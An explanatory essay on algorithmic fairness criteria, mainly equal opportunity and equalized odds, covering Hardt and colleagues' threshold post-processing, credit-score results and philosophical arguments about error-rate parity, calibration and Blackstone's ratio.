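Hardt and colleagues show that, with the best rule for each target, the total cost is a convex function of the true positive rate. It falls to a minimum and then rises, so the lender can find the best target without trying them all. The lender can compare two targets, one third and two thirds of the way along the range, and discard the outer third next to the one with the higher cost. Repeating this narrows the range quickly.

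The example of the hypothetical lender shows how costs decide the outcome. Suppose the lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, and that a stricter cutoff for group 1 would approve 560 of the 800 repayers (a true positive rate of 70%) and 30 of the 200 defaulters.

| | Group 1 profit | Group 2 profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoffs (true positive rates of 90% and 70%) | 600 | 150 | 750 |
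| Both groups at 90% | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Both groups at 70% | 500 | 150 | 650 |

The lender earns more at 70% than under the other option that satisfies equal opportunity. It would meet the criterion by refusing 160 more repayers in group 1, and nobody in group 2 would gain a loan. A lender that wants to help group 2 must build that aim into the costs, for example by counting a refused repayer as a loss in its own right, or set a minimum true positive rate. The method finds the lowest-cost way to equalize the rates, which may make one group worse off.

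### Why equalized odds usually needs randomization

With one fixed cutoff per group, equalized odds is possible only at a point where all the groups' ROC curves meet.

By randomizing between cutoffs and decisions that ignore the score, the lender can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal, which represents deciding by lottery. Each group therefore has a region of achievable points, and the lender must choose a point that lies in every group's region.

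Any sensible choice lies on the upper-left edge of the shared region. That edge follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate, so the worst-predicted group limits performance for every group. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive for the lender to improve its predictions for that group, since it cannot do better any other way.

The lender uses two cutoffs for each group that needs randomization. It approves everyone above the higher cutoff, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves applicants in between at random, each with the same probability.

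In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) calculated how Hardt's classifier affects individual applicants, using the same 2003 credit data as Hardt and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 100, white applicants who score 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being almost as safe as the one with 25. Black applicants in the range of scores where their loans are decided at random have a 97.2% chance, and no white applicant is given that probability.

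Small and colleagues replaced the flat band with a smooth curve, so that a higher score never lowers an applicant's chance of a favorable decision. The error rates still matched almost exactly, and accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. The decisions remain partly random, so two applicants with the same score can receive different answers.

Equal opportunity avoids the problem because each group needs only one fixed cutoff, as long as the group's curve has no gaps. Gaps occur when many people share the same score. If the model gives only a yes or no, without a score, the lender may have to randomize for equal opportunity as well.

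Post-processing loses little when the original score is good. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best possible rule under either criterion can be built from the ideal score, meaning each person's true probability of a positive label given everything the data record. They also bound the damage from an imperfect score:

extra expected loss ≤ 2√2 × d

Here d is the largest gap, at any cutoff and in any group or label class, between the share of people whom the actual score puts above the cutoff and the share whom the ideal score puts above it. The loss from a wrong decision is at most 1. If d is 0.01, the average loss per decision from post-processing the actual score is at most about 0.028 higher than under the best fair rule. This bound only compares two fair rules, and both may be inaccurate. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing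 only when that is no longer an option.

### The credit-score study

In their study of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting. They based that figure on a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, at which 18% of people later defaulted on at least one account. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing a non-defaulter.

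| Rule | How the lender sets cutoffs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | A cutoff for each race at its own break-even score | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cutoff for everyone at the overall break-even score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | A cutoff for each race, so that the same share of non-defaulters qualifies | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two cutoffs for each race, with random decisions in between | 80.2% |
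| Demographic parity | A cutoff for each race, so that the same share of all applicants qualifies | 69.8% |

Under equal opportunity, a lender gives up 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what it gives up under demographic parity. Under equalized odds, it gives up 19.8%, almost three times as much as under equal opportunity. The scores predicted default best for white people, and a lender can still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalized odds, so non-defaulters of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

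Under equal opportunity, minority applicants who will default get loans more easily than white applicants who will default. Hardt and colleagues accept this because the lender bears the cost and can reduce it by predicting better.

Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters qualify more easily than the others, which reverses their position under a single cutoff.

For their profit figures, Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account, although the chance of default on an individual new loan at the same score was only about 2%. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly, so the rules may look further apart than they would for a real lender.

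It is also unclear how many people the comparison by race includes. Responsibly, a software toolkit for auditing models, includes a public version of the data in which the race groups total 174,047 people. If Hardt and colleagues used the same groups, the comparison covers fewer than 60% of the 301,536 scores. The results are best read as an illustration from 2003 data.

### How people use the method now

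Separate cutoffs are still among the most widely used ways to adjust a finished model, according to *CAFP* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) first uses randomized post-processing to equalize error rates, then changes the stakes of the decision, and so people's behaviour, to achieve predictive parity as well.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) provides the best evidence that simple post-processing still competes with newer methods. Many researchers had claimed to beat post-processing by altering the training data or the training itself. Their comparisons were often unequal because the newer methods started from more accurate models or allowed a gap in error rates where post-processing allowed none.

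Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models across 11 tests, mostly on American census survey data. To compare them fairly, they reset each model's group cutoffs for accuracy alone, which removed the effect of any fairness constraint. They then post-processed the most accurate model to every level of error-rate gap between groups. In every test, it matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at the same level. Hardt co-wrote both papers, but the code is public. The study covered equalized odds but not equal opportunity, and tabular data but not images or text.

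Cruz and Hardt also showed how to allow a small gap between the groups' error rates. If the lender tolerates a difference of, say, 5 percentage points in each error rate, the groups no longer have to share one point on the ROC diagram, and the best pair of points can be found by linear programming, a standard optimization method. In one of their examples, a 5-point tolerance removed the need to randomize. They published the method as a Python package called error-parity.

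Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extended the geometry to several criteria at once. Their method picks a point in each group's achievable region so that approval rates, error rates and the share of positives among approved people all differ between groups by no more than a set tolerance. It then mixes cutoffs to reach those points while changing as few of the original decisions as possible. On COMPAS and census income data, it met all the criteria approximately, with little loss of accuracy. Chouldechova's result rules out meeting them all exactly when base rates differ, except in special cases.

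Other work in 2026 makes the method easier to adjust or avoids its use of group membership. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) writes each group's cutoff for equal opportunity as a function of a single number, so users can change the balance between fairness and accuracy after training. The method in *CAFP* queries the model twice for each person and averages the results, and it does not require the person's group at prediction time.

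That matters because separate cutoffs treat people differently based on group. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits racial discrimination in any part of a credit transaction, and it is unclear whether a lender could lawfully set a different cutoff for each race.

Post-processing can widen the gap in error rates that it is meant to narrow. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a popular tool in the Fairlearn software package, in eight evaluations in areas such as lending, health care and criminal justice. Under the equalized odds setting, the gap shrank in 15 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, five of which used the same law school data. It grew in the other six. For one model of agricultural lending, it rose from 7 to 18 percentage points.

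Narla traced several of the failures to how people use the tool:

- The tool chose its cutoffs on the same records that had trained the model. A random forest, a type of model that can almost memorize its training data, looks far more accurate on those records than on new people, so the cutoffs do not carry over. In tests of demographic parity, choosing cutoffs on held-back records turned two failures into improvements.
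- Some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those groups, one model's gap in error rates before any correction fell from 100 to about 30 percentage points.
- Randomized decisions changed between identical runs of the program until Narla fixed the random seed, a number that makes a computer repeat the same "random" choices.

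Narla did not test equal opportunity on its own. This criterion avoids most of the problems with randomization but is more sensitive to small group sizes, because only the positives count towards the true positive rate. If a group has 50 people in the records and a base rate of 20%, the lender sets that group's cutoff based on 10 people, and changing the decision for one of them would move the true positive rate by 10 percentage points.

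## Why qualified people in different groups should face the same risk of rejection

The hypothetical lender refuses 10% of the repayers in group 1 and 30% of those in group 2. The moral argument against this difference has four premises:

1. People who would repay a loan, succeed in a job or course, or benefit from a treatment have a claim to the favourable decision.
2. An institution that predicts the future will make errors, so it cannot promise these people the right decision. What it can owe them is a chance of getting it.
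3. That chance should not depend on a person's group.
4. Where prediction is poor, the institution should bear the cost, rather than the applicant.

Someone who accepts all four premises will want equal false negative rates. Cole relied on the premise about cost when she defended her rule, and so did Hardt and colleagues.

Philosophers dispute every premise of this argument. Some critics also think the decisions in question are unfair, but for reasons error rates do not capture. Long, who rejects equal error rates as a measure of fairness, thinks it may be fairest to abolish most pretrial detention.

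### Claims to a loan, a job or a treatment

*Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (Castro, 2024) applies the philosopher John Broome's account of claims to automated decisions. A claim is a duty-based reason to give someone a good. The duty is owed to that person, such as a duty to meet a need, respect a right or repay a kindness. A lender's wish for profit is a reason to approve a safe borrower, but it doesn't give the borrower a claim because it isn't a duty to them. Broome holds that fairness requires institutions to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

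The argument does not assume that anyone has a right to a private company's money. A lender that offers loans to people who will repay them has set its own standard, and an applicant who meets that standard can object to being treated worse than others who meet it.

Whether the label picks out the people with a claim depends on the decision. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) compare three cases in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*. A loan helps only borrowers who can repay it, and a preventive treatment with severe side effects helps only patients who would otherwise fall ill, so in both cases the label identifies the people who benefit. Unqualified candidates gain as much from a job interview as qualified ones, so the claim to an interview has to rest on merit.

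Some qualified people also have stronger claims than others. Castro imagines a programme that gives therapy vouchers to people who would otherwise commit crimes, where those who would commit more crimes need the vouchers more. A binary label puts someone who would commit one crime in the same class as someone who would commit ten, so equal false negative rates don't show whether the people with greater need get more help. The programme could sort people into several classes by need and compare the groups within each class, but few records measure need that finely.

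The same decision can also be worth more to one person than to another. Weerts and colleagues point out that an interview matters more to someone who is unemployed, so equal chances of an interview can still leave groups unequally well off. Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. This is a good reason to look beyond error rates, but it does not excuse a high refusal rate among people in group 2 who would repay, since they still go without their loans.

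### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

Hardt and colleagues took the name of their criterion from a much older debate in political philosophy. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) divides the main views in that debate into formal ones, which concern a single competition, and substantive ones, which concern people's chances over a lifetime. It illustrates the difference with the example of a college that has applicants' test scores.

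| View | What it requires | What the college does |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The college judges applicants on relevant merit alone | Sets one cutoff for everyone |
| Formal-plus | The test's errors do not follow group lines | Lowers the cutoff for a group whose ability the test underestimates |
| Luck egalitarian | Luck does not affect who succeeds | Admits applicants who rank equally high within their own group |
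| Rawlsian | Equally talented people have equal prospects | Does the same, and adds tutoring and scholarships for students who had fewer resources |

The philosopher Bernard Williams showed the weakness of the formal view with an imaginary society that opens its warrior class to anyone who passes a test. Only warriors' children have the training to pass, so other children have no realistic chance. Equal false negative rates would not help them. If 30 out of 100 warriors' children and 2 out of 100 other children would make good warriors, and the test identifies all 32, the false negative rate is zero in both groups.

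Joseph Fishkin, a legal scholar, proposed the formal-plus view for tests that underestimate some groups. He would give members of those groups bonus points to make the predictions more accurate. Arif Khan and colleagues say that Hardt and colleagues' criterion captures this view exactly, because it compares true positive rates between groups and adjusts the cutoffs until those rates match.

The match is less exact than that, because a test can produce unequal error rates without underestimating anyone. In Cole's Case B, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Fishkin's reasoning gives no reason for bonus points there, but Cole's rule still sets a lower cutoff for the minority. The rule therefore has to be justified by the claims of potentially successful applicants.

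In 2019, Heidari and colleagues proposed a closer link to substantive views, using economists' models of equality of opportunity. According to Arif Khan and colleagues, Heidari's group matched equalized odds, demographic parity and equal accuracy to John Rawls's principle that equally talented and willing people should have equal prospects wherever they start in society. They assumed that Rawls's principle concerns effort in absolute terms, while luck egalitarians measure it relative to other people in the same circumstances. The economist John Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism, for instance, treats an applicant at the 80th percentile of a poor group as having made the same effort as one at the 80th percentile of a rich group.

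In lending, an absolute measure treats two people who would repay as equals, no matter how much harder it was for one of them to become creditworthy. The repayment label then has to capture everything that could justify approving one person and refusing another. This is a strong assumption, and a luck egalitarian would reject it if poverty or discrimination made repayment harder for one group.

Arif Khan and colleagues reject most of the mapping but accept its account of Roemer. They argue that Rawls's principle does not measure effort in absolute terms, and that it applies to a person's lifetime prospects, which a rule about one decision cannot secure.

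Weerts and colleagues give equalized odds a substantive justification. If injustice has already left a group with a lower base rate, its members may reasonably object to a classifier that reproduces the injustice, and a more lenient policy towards them may be fair. The justification does not cover every case. If a false positive and a false negative do equal harm, a classifier that is equally accurate for two groups harms them equally, even if it violates equalized odds by making only false positives in one group and only false negatives in the other.

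### Whether a group's error rate is anyone's chance

Broome also connects claims to chances. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either leaves the other's claim unsatisfied. Broome's solution is a lottery that gives each the same chance, which is fair to some extent. The philosopher Sune Holm applied this idea to prediction. Innocent defendants have equal claims to acquittal, so on Holm's view they should have equal chances of it, whatever their race.

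Long argues that equal error rates get their appeal from cases that require no prediction. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but there are only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each person a 20% chance of missing out, so men and women would be excluded at the same expected rate. A lender, however, does not know which applicants will repay. It has to decide each case on an estimate, weighing the risk of refusing a repayer against the risk of approving a defaulter.

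Castro raises another objection, which he and Michele Loi had earlier made to Holm's account. A group's false negative rate is usually not the chance of rejection that any qualified member faces. The lender's rule always makes the same decision for the same score, so a repayer in group 2 with a score of 95% is certain to get a loan, and one with a score of 40% is certain not to. The 30% rate is an average over people whose chances of rejection are either zero or one, so equalizing it across groups does not give individuals equal chances.

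One reply is to compare people's prospects. In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari call a decision rule unfair if it gives different prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. The 30% figure describes the prospects of someone we know only to be a repayer in group 2. But the prospects change with the description. Once we add the person's score, the figure becomes 0% or 100%, so defenders have to explain why the description should include only label and group. Their best answer is that whether someone has a claim depends on their label, and the score is only the institution's evidence about that label.

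Castro's own solution is to ask what caused the decision. A lottery can be fair even if the laws of physics already determine who will win, as long as nobody loses because of, say, who their friends are. Castro applies the same test to a law school that predicts applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and admission test scores, and admits anyone predicted to score above 3.7.

In the example, a white man of average ability and conscientiousness has a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150. The model predicts 3.8, and he gets in. If he had been a Black woman with the same ability and conscientiousness, obstacles such as racism would have lowered her college average to 3.0 and her test score to 145. The model would have predicted 3.5, and the school would have rejected her. If only ability and conscientiousness give someone a claim to a place, the system is unfair to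 her.

On this view, unequal error rates are evidence that group membership may have influenced decisions, and equal error rates are not enough for fairness. Castro compares two admission systems that are equally accurate overall. One uses each applicant's two best scores from three attempts at a test, and the other uses only the parents' level of education. A qualified applicant rejected under the first system could easily have scored better on another day, while one rejected under the second would have been rejected almost regardless of what they did.

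The counterfactual test is harder to apply than a comparison of error rates because it requires a causal model of how race and sex affect grades. Castro acknowledges that nobody can directly observe whether each decision had the right causes, so he expects people to keep using error rates as evidence.

### Long's two discussion sections

Long also challenges the premise that a qualified person's chance of rejection should not depend on their group. In his main example, the favourable decision is an A grade, so the false negatives are students who deserve an A but get a B.

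A teacher grades essays from two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 20% of the Bs go to essays that deserve an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
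| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about his section, because the teacher graded both sections in the same way. Filbert therefore has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long argues that nobody can complain that a difference between groups is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group.

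He strengthens the point by supposing that the teacher graded section 1 more harshly and gave 12 Bs, a quarter of them by mistake. The false negative rate in section 1 would be 15%, still far below 40%, but Filbert should now prefer section 2.

Long adds that equalizing the rates would mean raising grades in section 2 or lowering them in section 1, and he sees no fairness-based reason to do either. He makes the same point with his cash-payment version of COMPAS.

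The example leaves out why the rates differ. If the teacher looks only at the essays and 40% of the deserving students in section 2 get a B, their essays must look weaker than those of deserving students in section 1. That could happen by chance, and moving Filbert to the other section would not change his essay. Race and sex, however, can affect the evidence. The rejected applicant in Castro's law school example would have had better grades and test scores as a white man, so she has a reason to wish she belonged to the other group.

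Long's argument therefore succeeds where group membership has no effect on the evidence, but it is much weaker where membership makes qualified people look less qualified. Even there, the complaint is about what produced the evidence, and an unequal error rate is a sign of that problem.

### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) gives a cleaner counterexample. Each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

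Hedden chooses coins for 20 people in each room and assumes that the flips match the stated chances exactly:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10, or 10% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10, or 30% | 4 of 10, or 40% |
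| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12, or 75% | 6 of 10, or 60% |

In Hedden's coin example, the error rates differ between the two rooms because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Unequal base rates cannot explain the difference, since the base rate is 50% in both rooms. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all fail. Hedden concludes that, of the eleven criteria he considers, only calibration is necessary for a predictor to be fair.

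Enforcing equal opportunity would make matters worse. Suppose people win a prize if the algorithm predicts that their coin will land heads. To raise room A's false negative rate to 40%, the organisers would have to withhold the prize at random from a third of the people with 75% coins, while everyone in room B with a 60% coin still received one. To lower room B's rate to 10% instead, they would have to give prizes to three quarters of the people there with 40% coins.

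Hedden acknowledges that the rooms differ from real groups. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence anyone's coin, whereas race and sex affect both people's behaviour and the evidence about them. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than the two rooms do. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be some evidence of unfairness, but denies that they are unfair in themselves.

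A reply to Hedden, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, builds on this gap. It argues that although the criteria are not necessary for every automated system, the coin case does not carry over to most systems now in use, and that the criteria might even be necessary for some of the most common ones.

Other defenders of equalized odds dispute who counts as a positive in Hedden's example. The algorithm makes its predictions before the coins are flipped, and it is odd to say that someone already has a claim because of how a future flip will turn out. If a claim has to rest on something true at the time of the decision, the natural candidate is the coin's bias. The positives are then the 12 people in room A and the 10 in room B whose coins favour heads. The algorithm identifies all of them, so the false negative rate is zero in both rooms.

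Some claims rest on settled facts, such as whether a defendant committed the crime. These claims have no equivalent of Hedden's coin, because the chance that the defendant did it is already 0% or 100%. The intuition that innocent people should face the same risk of conviction, whichever group they belong to, is also strongest in these cases.

This reply preserves the principle but makes it harder to audit. A lender's records show who repaid, not who was reliable when they applied. A reliable borrower who loses a job and defaults is recorded as a negative. Even if the lender's rule were as good as Hedden's algorithm, the recorded false negative rates could be 10% and 40% for the two groups, and an auditor with only the records could not tell this lender from an unfair one.

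### Infra-marginality

The coins illustrate a general problem called infra-marginality, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres identified in research on police searches. An error rate is an average over everyone in a label class, including people far from the cutoff. Two groups can therefore have very different error rates even if the decision-maker treats borderline cases the same way.

The lender's score is calibrated, so with one cutoff of 70%, a borderline applicant in either group has a 70% chance of repaying, but a larger share of group 2's repayers fall below the cutoff. When the lender lowers group 2's cutoff to close this gap, borrowers repay only 44% of the extra loans, yet the lender still refuses a group 1 applicant with a 65% chance of repaying.

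Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) brought the argument into machine learning in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. They grant that unequal error rates seem to indicate a badly designed algorithm or bad data, but argue that criteria of this kind have deep statistical limitations. They prove that, for a college that values both academic preparation and diversity, common fairness criteria almost always lead to an admissions policy that the college could improve on both counts. In the announcement of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel adds that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

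The argument's weak point is that it takes the scores as given. Hedden's labels give everything anyone could know about a coin, but a credit score reflects only what the lender has found out. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay. The lender's records on group 1 are detailed enough to predict perfectly who will repay. For group 2, it has only a postcode that all the applicants share, so each of them scores 50%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. With a single cutoff of 70%, the lender approves all the repayers in group 1 and none in group 2.

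The 50 repayers in group 2 clearly have a complaint, even though every applicant faces the same standard. Long accepts that calibration is not enough for fairness. He thinks people can object that a tool is less accurate than it needs to be, or that someone chose it to disadvantage their group. He and the defenders of equal error rates therefore agree that something has gone wrong here, but they disagree about the remedy. Long would ask for a better predictor and would not adjust the cutoffs merely to make the rates match.

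### Belief, action and the ratio of errors

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman argues that error rates are relevant to fairness. She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker does, and error rates are relevant to that choice. If law-abiding Black and white defendants are not equally likely to get a misleading score, a court has reason to question whether and how to use the scores.

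Hellman focuses on the ratio between the two kinds of error. On ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the rate of wrong higher-risk ratings divided by the rate of wrong low-risk ratings is about 1.6 for Black defendants and about 0.5 for white defendants. The tool thus erred towards overstating risk for Black defendants and understating it for white ones.

A court that cared less about detaining harmless Black defendants would produce this pattern, but so would a calibrated score with one cutoff if the groups' base rates differed. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although nothing unfair has happened. This is consistent with Hellman's claim that an unequal ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness, for example because the data contain bias or the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, but is not unfair in itself.

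Critics can question her division between belief and action because, as Hedden points out, some philosophers think a belief can itself wrong someone. In one of their examples, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman took him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. The woman's belief that he was staff seems objectionable even apart from her request.

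Long's account also connects belief directly to action, because a decision-maker combines the probability that a person belongs to the positive class with the value of each possible outcome to get a cutoff. If a lender gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, it should approve anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If a wrongful refusal also does 1 unit of harm to an applicant in group 2, perhaps because other lenders turn these applicants away too, the cutoff for group 2 falls to one half.

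Separate cutoffs can therefore be fair on Long's view, but because of the harm that errors do, not because base rates differ. They would equalize false negative rates only by coincidence. Long allows error rates one indirect role. If a community's harmless members are often jailed, each further detention may do more damage, which would justify a stricter standard for detaining its members.

Long thinks calibration, unlike equal error rates, is necessary once the decision-maker has set the right cutoffs. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants, and a court detains everyone who scores 8. Black defendants with that score have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, compared with 20% for white defendants.

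Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) argues against this part of the critics' case in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*. He considers a job market in which past sexism has left men more likely to be qualified for certain jobs. A hypothetical interview panel in this market passes 80% of qualified candidates and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

| | 100 men | 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates | 60 | 40 |
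| Qualified candidates who pass | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified candidates who pass | 8 | 12 |
| Share of passes who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The error rates are equal, but a pass means something different for men and women. To make it mean the same thing, the panel would have to mark women more strictly than men who performed equally well. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think fairness requires this, or even counts in favor of it, and he thinks many others would agree. He argues that if a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, it is hard to see why it should be unfair in a court that uses an algorithm.

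He is confident that the two contexts should be judged alike, but less sure how. One could require calibration in both and accept that the panel is unfair. His argument weakens the view that calibration should always take priority when it conflicts with equal error rates, but it does not show that equal error rates are the right criterion. He leaves open the possibility that neither defines fairness.

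### Who pays for poor prediction

The premise about cost is easiest to accept when the institution can improve its predictions. The lender that knows only group 2's postcode could collect payment records, but the applicants cannot make it do so. Equal opportunity gives the lender a reason to collect them, because equalizing false negative rates is expensive with a weak score. With only a postcode, the lender would have to approve everyone in group 2, including 50 defaulters, to match group 1's false negative rate of zero.

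Some of an institution's uncertainty, however, comes from injustice elsewhere. Hedden thinks other policies should often deal with that injustice. He gives the example of a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality, where charging every driver the same fee and cutting taxes for low earners works better than a complicated fee with exemptions. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate predictor alone and address disadvantage directly. Hedden concedes that this may be politically impossible, and that the makers of a predictor often have no power over taxes or criminal justice. In such cases there can be good reason to change even a fair predictor.

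A more damaging objection is that equal false negative rates do not ensure that the institution pays. The hypothetical lender earned more by equalizing the true positive rates at 70% than at 90%, although the lower rate meant refusing more people in group 1 who would have repaid and helped nobody in group 2.

Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit raised against egalitarian theories. If equality is all that matters, making some people worse off counts as an improvement even when it helps nobody. Weerts and colleagues apply the objection to Hardt and colleagues' method, which usually achieves equalized odds by making worse decisions about the groups the model predicts well. In medicine, missing more illness in the group with the better predictions doesn't help patients in the other group.

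The objection has less force when places are limited, because rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another. In Cole's Case B, her rule barely changes the college's success rate, but it admits about eight fewer majority applicants who would succeed, so most of the burden falls on other applicants. Weerts and colleagues suggest that this can be justified if a wrongful refusal does more harm to members of a historically marginalized group. That justification depends on the unequal harm, which the premise about institutions bearing the burden does not establish.

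Broome's theory gives defenders a reply to the levelling-down objection. He distinguishes fairness from goodness, which requires institutions to satisfy as many claims as they can. A lottery that gives two patients a 49% chance each of getting a kidney, with a 2% chance that the kidney is destroyed, is as fair as one that gives them 50% each. It is still the wrong lottery to hold because it risks wasting the kidney. By the same reasoning, the lender's two options are equally fair to repayers, but the lender should choose the 90% option because more people with a claim get loans.

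A defender who makes this argument must supplement equal opportunity, for example with a rule against lowering any group's true positive rate. The lender then bears the cost, as Cole and Hardt intended, but so do the extra borrowers who default. In the example, the lender loses 150 units of profit, a fifth of the total.

Better prediction can avoid much of this downside, and Hellman thinks it is the most promising way to make algorithms fairer. In her example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people. A model that cannot use race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of some Black defendants. A model that can use race could count unstable housing only for white defendants. Hellman argues that using race to decide which other traits are relevant is not always unequal treatment, though many developers assume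 that American law forbids it.

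## Why false negatives are put before false positives

Equal opportunity places no requirement on how a lender treats people who will default. The usual defence is that refusing someone who would repay is worse than approving someone who will default, because only the person who would repay has a claim to the loan. The best-known form of this asymmetry argument comes from criminal law.

### The presumption of innocence and Blackstone's ratio

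In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard the US Supreme Court made a constitutional requirement in *In re Winship* (1970). If Y=1 marks an innocent defendant and D=1 an acquittal, a wrongful conviction is a false negative and a wrongful acquittal is a false positive. Courts accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

In the 1760s, the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This can be read as a ratio of harms, with a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If a defendant is guilty with probability p, the expected harm is then 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so a court should convict only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%.

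Some people instead read Blackstone's ratio as a target for how many errors of each kind a court should make. The two readings can give different results. If 100 defendants each have a 95% chance of being guilty, a court with a 91% standard convicts them all. About five of them are innocent, so all the court's errors are wrongful convictions, even though it weighed the harms as the ratio suggests.

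The ratio does not transfer directly to lending. If refusing someone who would repay were ten times as bad as approving someone who would default, a lender should approve anyone with more than a 9% chance of repaying. But the hypothetical lender gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it needs a 67% chance of repayment to break even. False positives hurt the lender more, so the case for treating false negatives as the worse error has to rest on the wrong done to applicants.

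*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* compares false negatives and false positives in several fields. In cancer screening, a missed case delays treatment, while a false alarm usually leads only to another test, so the missed case is more than ten times as bad. In consumer credit, according to the paper, withholding credit from people who deserve it does more social harm than lending to people who can't repay. However, its formula for credit gives false negatives the smaller weight, which contradicts this explanation. In criminal justice, the paper describes the balance as hard to strike, because failing to prosecute can endanger a community and prosecuting too many people can stigmatize one. The claim that one error is worse therefore needs a separate argument for each type of decision.

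### A low error rate and an equal error rate

Even where the asymmetry is clear, it supports a low false negative rate for everyone, which is different from an equal rate across groups. Suppose a lender can choose between two rules that approve the same number of defaulters, and each group contains 1,000 repayers.

| | 5% and 8% rule | 20% and 20% rule |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, group 1 | 5% | 20% |
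| False negative rate, group 2 | 8% | 20% |
| Repayers refused, group 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Repayers refused, group 2 | 80 | 200 |
| Repayers refused, total | 130 | 400 |
| Meets equal opportunity | No | Yes |

If wrongful refusals are the errors that matter most, the lender should choose the 5% and 8% rule, which refuses 270 fewer repayers and lowers the rate of wrongful refusals in both groups. But that rule violates equal opportunity, while the 20% and 20% rule satisfies it. Someone who prefers the 20% and 20% rule must believe that closing a gap of 3 percentage points justifies 270 more wrongful refusals, or 90 per point.

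The case for equal rates needs a separate premise, that a qualified person's chance of refusal should not depend on their group. The previous section examined this parity argument. In this example, it gives the lender a good reason to look at group 2, where 30 more repayers would get loans if its rate matched group 1's. Both arguments support lowering group 2's rate to 5%. They conflict only if the lender proposes to close the gap by refusing more people in group 1.

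In criminal law, Blackstone's ratio supports one demanding standard of proof for every defendant, but it does not imply that innocent people from different groups will face the same risk of conviction. The evidence against innocent people may look stronger in one group than in another. A single standard then produces different rates of wrongful conviction, for the same reason that a single credit cutoff refuses different shares of the people who would repay in each group.

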